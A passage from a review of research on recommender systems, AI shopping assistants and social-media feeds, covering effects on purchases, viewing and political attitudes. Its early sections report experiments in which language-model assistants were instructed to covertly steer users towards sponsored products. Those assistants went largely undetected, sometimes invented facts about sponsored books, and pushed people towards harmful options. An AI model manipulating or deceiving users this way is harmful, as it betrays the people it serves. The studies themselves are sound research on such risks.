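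The social-proof version raises a bigger problem because its claim about other guests may have been false. Participants read in one explanation that many guests booking in the area had chosen a hotel for its environmental certificate. The researchers checked that the language model described the certificates correctly. But the data they report collecting for each hotel covered its facilities, location, picture and certificates, which don't show why other guests booked it. If the claim was false, the experiment tested deception as well as nudging. A company using language models to write such explanations would have to supply real figures about its customers and check that the text matched them.

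### Assistants that steer people towards a product

Besides ordering and labelling products as a ranked list does, a conversational assistant can ask what someone wants and then argue for a particular product. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) tested such an assistant with 528 people in the United Kingdom in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Participants chatted for ten minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*.

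The researchers told the assistant to subtly favour one of two books without lying. It mentioned that book almost twice as often as the other and adapted its arguments to each reader. It described the suspense in *Kafka on the Shore* to a reader who liked thrillers, and the emotional depth of *Norwegian Wood* to a reader who preferred character-driven stories.

About 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so this figure compares a push towards one book with a push towards the other. If both pushes were equally strong, each would have changed the choices of about 18% of people compared with a neutral assistant.

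About 39% of participants didn't notice the steering, even though the instructions had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and participants could earn a bonus for answering correctly. The steering still worked on those who noticed it. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so it can't show how many people would have suspected steering where there was none.

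Salvi and colleagues included this kind of persuasion in their experiments, with 2,012 participants in total. They used five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. In three of the groups, they told the assistant to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The last column in the table shows what share of the books people named were sponsored, on average, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

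| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant that persuades and hides its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion influenced far more people than position did. The assistants praised the sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but this did not predict which conversations would succeed, perhaps because it hardly varied. Success was more closely linked to caveats about the other books and to flat, brief descriptions of them. An assistant can therefore steer people without exaggerating, by making the alternatives sound dull. The link is a correlation, however, because the assistants chose when to use each tactic and may have used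 these tactics more on people who were already easier to persuade.

The assistants sometimes made false claims, and these appeared about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Inventing facts about a book is deception, so the experiment measures the combined effect of deception and of nudging through selective but accurate descriptions.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported noticing any bias. In the earlier travel site example, steering was profitable unless seven in eight users noticed it. If users of real services notice steering as rarely as these participants did, the risk of losing users will do little to discourage it.

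Labels helped less than the researchers had predicted. In the labelled version, the page marked each promoted book as "Sponsored" and participants read a warning beforehand, yet more than half still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version, but the drop was not statistically significant. The reported margins of error allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise, so labels may still have a moderate effect. The researchers also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable than if they had tested both groups at the same time.

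*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found a similar problem in an experiment with 179 people, where a chatbot worked advertisements into its answers. Even with a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. Participants found answers with undisclosed advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without any, but those who saw a disclosure trusted the chatbot less. Users may therefore trust a company that discloses its advertisements less than a competitor that hides them.

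### Did the steering leave people worse off?

Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their chosen book for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group.

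The researchers conclude that the assistants created real conviction. This is possible, but the test is crude because it shows only whether a book was worth more than $1 to the person who chose it. If persuasion led someone to swap a book worth $8 to her for one worth $3, she would keep either book, and the test would miss her $5 loss.

Another trial gives clearer evidence of harm because the researchers defined in advance which options were harmful. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave 233 people financial and emotional decisions to discuss with an AI agent. Some agents had hidden incentives and instructions to influence people covertly. People who talked to these agents were significantly more likely to shift towards harmful options, and away from the best ones, than people who talked to a neutral agent.

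Users may be able to protect themselves by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models that had instructions to favour sponsored products. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) to the user's message removed the effect of those instructions in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The tests involved no human participants, so they don't show whether people would think to make such a request, and people who haven't noticed the steering have little reason to.

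These experiments show what an assistant could do if a company told it to persuade people, but their hidden persuasion differs from the advertisements now running in real assistants. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), most companies that show advertisements in assistants use clearly labelled sponsored units. ChatGPT, for example, may show them below its answers to users on its free and cheapest plans. Anthropic says that Claude will carry none. This account relies on the companies' own documentation.

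### Small samples and small stakes

Publication bias could make nudges look more powerful than they are, because journals prefer positive results and small studies get them only when they find large effects. Suppose a nudge raises the share of people who pick an item from 50% to 55%, and many researchers each test it on 100 people, half with the nudge and half without. A difference would have to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. Only about one study in fourteen would find a significant benefit, and if journals published only those studies, readers would see effects about four times the true one or larger.

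The median study in Jesse and Jannach's review had 100 participants, excluding two outliers. With samples this small, eight successes in eleven studies would be surprising if the nudges had small effects and researchers had published every result. The count may also overstate how well nudging works, because a study that tested several nudges counted as a success if only one of them worked.

The analysis Koralus cites fits this suspicion, since it found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias. Defenders of nudging can reply that a weak average over very different techniques could combine defaults that work well with reminders that do nothing. Halimeh and colleagues cite pooled evidence that the effectiveness of nudges varies substantially between techniques and settings, so they don't present their own results as a general ranking. This variation is a good reason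 not to dismiss every nudge, but it doesn't make the effect sizes in small published studies more reliable. Someone who claims that a particular nudge works still needs a large study of that nudge.

The experiments on assistants are less vulnerable to this criticism. Werner and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues both preregistered their studies, recording their plans before collecting data. Salvi and colleagues also reported several results that contradicted their predictions, such as the weak effect of labels. With about 400 people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 26.8% to 61.2%.

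The main weakness of these experiments is that participants had little at stake in their choices. The books in Salvi and colleagues' catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of participants took $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Participants in Werner and colleagues' experiment didn't receive either novel. People with so little at stake are easy to sway. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up online, which an ordinary shopper could do.

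Halimeh and colleagues found similar effects for coffee and hotels, and they conclude that their explanations work for both minor and major purchases. But the hotels had fictional names and no prices, so nobody was risking money on a bad stay. The study also hid price, brand and customer ratings, which left the explanation as one of the few things that could influence the choice. On a real booking site, the hidden information would influence it too.

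An experiment in which people pick a free book is much better evidence about feeds than about loans or medical treatment. Most choices on a video or music service have similarly low stakes, so people may be just as easy to sway there. With loans or medical treatment, people have more reason to check what an assistant tells them.

Most of these tasks also consisted of a single short session, so they can show that a recommendation changed a choice, but not whether it changed what the person would want a month later. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could make an assistant more persuasive as people come to trust it, or make people more sceptical. For example, a reader who enjoys three recommended books may stop looking at alternatives, while one who is disappointed three times may stop asking the assistant. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow the same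 people for weeks while they spend their own time and money.

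## Field experiments on what people watch and buy

Companies test changes to their recommenders on live services, where people spend their own time and money and usually don't know they are taking part. These field experiments record what people click, watch and buy, sometimes for weeks. To work out who gained from a change, economists also estimate consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus its price and, in many models, minus the effort of finding it. They can't observe this directly, so they infer it from people's choices.

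### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia once showed some of its customers hotels in random order and later released the data for a data-mining competition. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) used 166,036 searches from this data, about a third of them with hotels in random order, to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality.

In the random lists, hotels in the top five places were about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than similar hotels below twentieth place. But people who had clicked on a hotel were equally likely to book it wherever it appeared in the list. In Expedia's ordinary ranking, the top hotels also got more bookings per click, because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels there.

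People may click near the top to save effort, or because they take a high position as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia often inserted at fixed positions in the list. An advertisement pushes the next hotel down one position without changing its rank among the hotels. People clicked less on hotels that had been pushed down, which suggests that effort matters. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92.

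Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data leave out anyone who saw a randomly ordered list and clicked on nothing. Still, the hotels cost about $160 a night on average, which suggests that position can affect people even when real money is at stake.

According to Ursu, ranking hotels by their estimated value to the customer would benefit both customers and Expedia. Compiani (2023) notes that favouring high-margin products maximises immediate revenue, but proposes a ranking that, on Expedia's data, gives higher consumer surplus and revenue than Expedia's own. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* uses data from about a million Travelocity sessions and separate randomised experiments, and finds that ranking by value to the consumer can raise a search engine's revenue. If these estimates are right, part of customers' losses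 at Expedia came from an inaccurate ranking and earned the company nothing.

### Personalised rankings and profit

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyses a large experiment at an online retailer. Some customers saw products in a personalised order, while others all saw the same bestseller list. Those with personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

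Extra searching could mean that customers saw more worth looking at or that they had trouble finding what they wanted. To tell which, Donnelly and colleagues fitted a model of how customers search and how the retailer ranks products. They inferred that the retailer gave some weight to profit, like the λ in the travel site's score, but that personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus. By this estimate, the retailer was trading with its customers. But this compares personalised rankings with a bestseller list, and a personalised ranking that ignored profit might have served customers even better.

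In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) estimated how much customers lose when a recommender system orders films to maximize profit. For half a year, a telecommunications company randomly varied the prices of recommended films and their positions on the television screen for more than 600,000 households. A higher price put people off less when the film was towards the left, the side from which people in that country read.

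This gives the company a reason to charge more for the films it highlights. Suppose a film costs the company $2 per rental. If each 1% price increase reduces rentals by 3%, the most profitable price is $3 in the type of model Zhang and colleagues use. If a better place on the screen shrinks that reduction to 2%, the most profitable price is $4.

Zhang and colleagues used the measured responses to simulate different recommenders. Customers got 8.44% less surplus on average from the recommender that maximised profit than from the one that was best for them, and 28.7% less for some sets of films. But they got at least as much surplus from the profit-maximising recommender as from several that companies commonly use, so whether it harmed them depends on which recommender it is compared with.

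The effect of left-hand placement on price sensitivity also faded during the experiment, perhaps because customers learned that prominent films weren't necessarily good. They would probably learn this more slowly if a company filled the prominent places with a mix of profitable films and good ones, instead of placing films at random as the experiment did.

Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues (2014), in *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems*, tested whether customers lose trust in a recommender that factors in profit. They compared it with one based only on product content. Customers used the two equally and bought at the same rate, but the profit-based one earned the firm more. A survey afterwards found no significant difference in trust. Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione (2016), in *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, report that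 balancing accuracy with profit increased purchases and did not affect trust.

Customers may have kept their trust because the recommendations were still good, and Panniello and colleagues did find more trust where recommendations were more accurate and varied. Customers may also not have noticed any difference. The firm made more profit, but the results don't show whether this was because customers paid more or because the products they bought cost the firm less.

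An experiment at one shop also can't show how sellers would respond if every customer got the new ranking, because customers in both groups usually face the same prices. In a model of hotel recommendations, Kaye finds that personalisation benefits consumers if hotels keep their prices fixed but harms them once hotels adjust. A real gain for customers in a shop's experiment could therefore disappear after the launch, when sellers change their prices.

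### Advertisements matched to personality

In a Facebook study by Matz and colleagues (2017), advertisements matched to personality drew more clicks and purchases. The researchers chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software decided which members of that audience saw it. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that this broke the randomisation, because the software looks for the people most likely to respond.

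This could produce a false result. Suppose half of an extraverted audience are keen shoppers, who click on 3% of advertisements, and the rest click on 1%. Two equally persuasive advertisements would each get clicks from 2% of a random sample of this audience. If Facebook shows one of them to a group that is 80% keen shoppers, its click rate rises to 2.6%, so it looks 30% more effective than the other.

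Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. In their favour, finding keener shoppers for one advertisement would normally raise its clicks among both introverts and extraverts. To produce the same pattern as matching, the software would have to raise clicks on a different advertisement in each audience. It could do so if it learned separately who responds to each combination of advertisement and audience, so the objection weakens the evidence but doesn't show that matching has no effect.

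The advertisers gained from the extra sales, if the effect is real, but customers gained only if they were glad of what they bought.

### Podcasts and autoplay

Holtz and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of podcast recommendations on Spotify, one based on a person's music listening and the other on what was popular in that person's demographic group. The personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by about 29%. They also reduced the variety of podcasts that each person streamed by about 12%, while variety across all users rose by about 6%.

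These last two results are compatible. If one listener moves from a mix of popular shows to mostly comedy and another moves to mostly history, each hears less variety but the two have less in common. Spotify gained engagement, and makers of less popular podcasts may have gained listeners. The narrower selection may have helped listeners find what they liked sooner, or it may have made them miss something they would have liked more.

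Schaffner and colleagues tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users in the United States. Switching it off reduced daily viewing and session length. This is better evidence that defaults matter on a real service than the few papers Jesse and Jannach found, although the size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was so small. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, so switching it off may inconvenience some viewers while saving others time they hadn't meant to spend on Netflix.

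### A reminder to go to sleep

Platforms also use nudges meant to reduce engagement. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report on a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the ordinary feed.

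Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of reminder videos for users in the campaign group. The bonus could move a reminder into the feed in place of another video, and it ended once a user had been shown one. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most about one in 3,200 of a user's recommendations over its eight days. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, whose reminders came from the ordinary ranking.

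During the campaign, the group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The difference shrank afterwards but lasted for weeks. The table shows the difference by week. Its figures for the campaign are slightly lower because they are based on weekly totals.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
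| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No significant difference |

The evidence is much stronger for late-night use than for total use, where the later differences were only just statistically significant.

These averages include the many people in the campaign group who never received a reminder. If the campaign worked only by showing people reminders, those who received one because of the bonus increased their late-night use by about 93% in the campaign week. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single short video, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender itself must have changed.

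### How the recommender could learn from the reminders

In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the recommender underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos before the campaign, so it shows them few and has little chance to correct its estimate. During the campaign, the bonus leads it to show one of these users a celebrity video at 2 a.m. When she watches it, the software raises its estimate of her interest and shows her more videos of related kinds, which she also watches. The new estimate remains after the bonus ends. They call this forced exploration because the campaign made the software show videos it would otherwise have left out.

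Their model expresses the change as

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × actual taste

where ω (omega) is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the user's responses are more informative. Suppose the ideal feed for a user would be 60% celebrity content, but the platform's estimate is 30%. If her ordinary viewing gives an ω of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 33%. Changing a recommender has costs, so the model assumes that the platform ignores small corrections, say those of 5 percentage points or less. If the campaign raises ω to 0.4, the estimate rises to 42% and the platform changes her feed.

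In this account, the user's tastes stay the same while the recommender's estimate of them changes, so the lasting rise in use is not by itself evidence that her preferences shifted. Weeks of different videos could also have given her new tastes, but it is hard to tell from viewing records whether the recommender discovered a taste or created it.

In the campaign group's feeds, games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%. The shares of anime, sports and celebrity entertainment also rose, while those of books, cars and news fell. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. Most of these changes lasted through the following eight weeks.

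### Rival explanations

Luo and colleagues considered whether the videos could have changed the users without any change in the recommender. If people had watched more because the reminders were new or striking, the effect should have faded once the promotion stopped, and it shouldn't have spread to games and sports.

A more serious possibility is that the videos advertised celebrity content. To test this, the researchers measured how often the platform recommended each kind of video separately from how often people played what it recommended. Advertising should make people more likely to play celebrity-related videos in particular. But people played a larger share of recommendations in almost every category, and the increase wasn't significantly larger for categories related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the software got better at choosing videos within each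 category. Still, the estimated increase was larger for categories more closely related to celebrities, and with only 38 categories the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

They also acknowledge that the celebrities may have made people fonder of the platform in general. This seems less likely because the campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which a different part of the app supplies. It also had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, as expected, because the bonus never applied to them.

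Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change among users who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the software had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Celebrity entertainment also gained a smaller share of the feed than games did, and much of its gain disappeared after the campaign, which is odd if the software had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities.

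Time of day might explain part of the change in the feed. The platform takes the hour into account when it scores videos, so if it recommends more games and anime at night, people who stay up later will see more of them even if the software has learned nothing new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because habit should repeat old viewing patterns. But a habit of staying up late could last for weeks and also change the mix of videos. That habit would not explain why a reminder to sleep first kept people awake.

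The reminder may have worked for some people. Among users who hadn't opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, those in the campaign group used it about 2% less at night than those in the control group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

The randomised comparison is good evidence that the campaign increased late-night use. The evidence about how it did so is indirect, because the researchers couldn't observe the software revising its estimates. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could show two groups the same reminders but exclude one group's responses from training. If late-night use rose and stayed high only in the group whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be the likely cause. Reminders from unknown speakers would also help show how much of the effect depended on the celebrities.

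### What viewing and sales data leave out

In Luo and colleagues' model, only a feed that better matches people's tastes makes them watch more. The model therefore can't describe someone who watches more but is worse off, as happens to the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when content becomes more moreish.

Estimates of consumer surplus account for more than viewing time does, but they still depend on inferring what things are worth to people from their choices. A model can adjust for one known influence, as Ursu's does for position, but if some other nudge makes a person more willing to buy, the model may treat her purchase as proof that she valued the product. Sales data would need to include returns, complaints and later ratings to show whether she was pleased with it.

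The sleep campaign would have been a good time to collect such evidence, because the platform had said how it wanted users to benefit. It could have asked a random sample of both groups the next day how well they had slept and when they had meant to stop watching. Luo and colleagues recommend combining experiments with surveys or measures of well-being, and they leave open whether the campaign made users better or worse off.

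## Field experiments on political beliefs

A feed might also change what people think about politics, which viewing and sales figures don't measure. To test this, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users for days or months and survey them before and after. The surveys cover issues in the news and affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the opposing one. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

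### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic feed. The researchers ran the experiment with Meta, which owns both platforms, for three months around the 2020 US election. They recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, and also to leave people less informed about the campaign and less politically active.

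People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

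This result is hard to interpret, mainly because the new feed changed many things at once. Seeing fewer insults might make a user warmer towards the other party, while seeing more political posts might make her colder. If the two effects cancelled out, the experiment would show no effect even though both changes had influenced her.

In 2026, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues published another experiment from the 2020 partnership, which isolated one kind of content. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes it in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For half of nearly 16,000 consenting users, the researchers spent three months removing posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. These users' exposure to such sources fell by about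 70%, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed, including belief in false claims.

Rizoiu points out that the change was small, affecting about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Misleading posts from sources the fact-checkers hadn't caught also stayed in the feed. So the result is good evidence about the effect of removing a few known offenders for three months, but weaker evidence about misinformation in general.

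### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its algorithm while these experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes them as aimed at slowing viral content and increasing the moderation of inflammatory posts. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, even though the measures altered the comparison group's feed partway through the study.

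Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. This drop matters most for the conclusion about exposure by Guess and colleagues, who had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. That difference made the algorithm seem to protect users against misinformation.

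The measures could explain part of that gap. If they cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from 3 November, for about 50 of the experiment's 90 days, and didn't affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32%. The algorithmic feed would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and election rumours may have surged at the same time.

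The measures' implications for people's attitudes are less clear. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic feed. If Meta's everyday feed was more polarising, switching from it to a chronological feed might have had an effect that this comparison would miss.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the system did change during the study, which affects the study's validity. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of Guess's co-authors, adds that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings harder to replicate.

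The platforms have changed too much for a repeat of the experiment to settle the matter. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, after the data collection had ended.

### Turning the algorithm on at X

Switching people to a chronological feed might also have little effect because the algorithm has already influenced them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 of these users had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect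 of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
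| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarisation, while turning it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. The combined result for turning it off was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back in the liberal direction.

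An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the range of opinion past about 5% of people. On one question, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The margin of error for the combined effect runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true shift could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

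A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and those by news organisations 58% less common.

### Why turning it off might not reverse the effect

People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow different accounts. At the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. That feed shows posts from every account a person follows, including any they discovered through the algorithm.

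Suppose a user follows 20 accounts, none of them run by activists, and after some weeks with the algorithm she also follows five activists. If all 25 accounts post equally often, activists now write a fifth of the posts in her chronological feed. An experiment that turns the algorithm on compares people like her with people who still see no activists. An experiment that turns it off compares a chronological feed in which activists write a fifth of the posts with an algorithmic feed in which they may write a quarter. The second difference is much smaller, so the experiment is less likely to detect an effect on opinions, even if the activists have influenced her all along.

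Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in the recorded feeds. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. Turning the algorithm off made no such difference. Messing, in a letter to *Science*, likewise suggests that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks people build on a platform. Changing how posts are ranked would leave those networks in place.

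The explanation also fits experiments in which people stop using a platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Unlike people who only change their feed, people who leave lose contact with the accounts they follow.

Other explanations are possible. People may still believe an argument that convinced them after they stop seeing the account that made it. The people who turned the algorithm on had also chosen a chronological feed earlier, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. Adjusting for such recorded differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A stronger test would turn the algorithm on for a randomly chosen group, turn it off again, and remove the newly followed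 accounts for half of the group.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) gathered reactions from four independent experts, who considered the study rigorous but had reservations. Celia Díaz Catalán said nobody knows whether the effect would last, grow or fade, and that the study can't show how the algorithm affects people new to X. Ramón Salaverría called a similar shift in other countries "only a hypothesis". Belén Laspra described the changes as shifts in specific attitudes, not in people's underlying political identity.

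About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed. The estimated shift therefore applies to people who newly turn it on, and multiplying it by the total number of X users would overstate how much the feed could still change public opinion.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can also change the ranking themselves by using a browser extension that rearranges posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 US election campaign, and described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the work in 2025.

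A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. These made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. After three days without changes, one group had flagged posts moved far down their feeds for a week, and another had extra flagged posts added that matched their political side. Each group had its own control group with unmodified feeds.

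People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on the feeling thermometer, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Together, these opposite effects are better evidence that the posts mattered than either would be alone. However, both margins of error almost reach zero, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second.

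Reducing hostile posts also lowered the anger and sadness that participants reported in surveys within the feed, and adding hostile posts raised both. These emotional effects weren't detectable in the final survey. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment, so the change in warmth could also have faded soon afterwards. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

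In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, some replaced political posts with others likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes, and one added news from reliable sources.

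Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The first survey received 16,823 responses and the last received 3,739. Participants who dropped out didn't differ detectably from those who stayed, but the losses still make the estimates less certain. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

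Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a narrowing of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of that increase. This comparison helps show the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that a new feed would undo whatever caused the rise.

A feed can also mislead people about what others think, as in the earlier example where nine posts in ten supported a policy that only half the public favoured. A team led by the psychologist William Brady studied this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They assigned 2,000 US partisans to one of three feeds on the social network Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed favoured engagement, one was chronological and one gave less weight to extreme political users.

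The engagement feed amplified hostile and moralised political posts, which the researchers argue distorts people's sense of how others normally talk about politics. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the third feed reduced this amplification without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform.

In comments published with Brady (2026), referees who assessed the plan worried that participants would open new, anonymous accounts without any of their friends. A feed might influence people less there because they have no reputation to protect, or more because they have no one they know to compare it with.

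Liu and colleagues (2025) studied recommended videos, rather than posts, in experiments that imitated YouTube. They found that short exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations, which keep offering people one side of an issue, had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones. The X experiment also suggests that a feed's influence could build up as people find new channels and return to them, and a brief exposure gives them little time to do that.

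### Reconciling the results

Duration alone can't explain why some experiments found effects and others didn't. Piccardi and colleagues found a change after one week, while Guess and colleagues found none after three months. The type of change made to the feed probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts that they expected to affect feelings towards the other party, whereas a chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, which may have opposing effects.

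The surveys also measured different things. Feelings about a party develop over many years, but people may have weaker views on a current court case or war. This could be why turning on X's algorithm changed opinions on current events without affecting partisanship. It might also explain part of the contrast with Facebook, although X is a more political platform and its algorithm promoted different content.

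Small effects are also easy to miss. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 17,000 to detect one of 0.03. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces the number of people needed. One of Brady's referees noted that effects in this field are usually much smaller than 0.1, so if a study of several hundred people per group finds no effect, that does not show that feeds are harmless.

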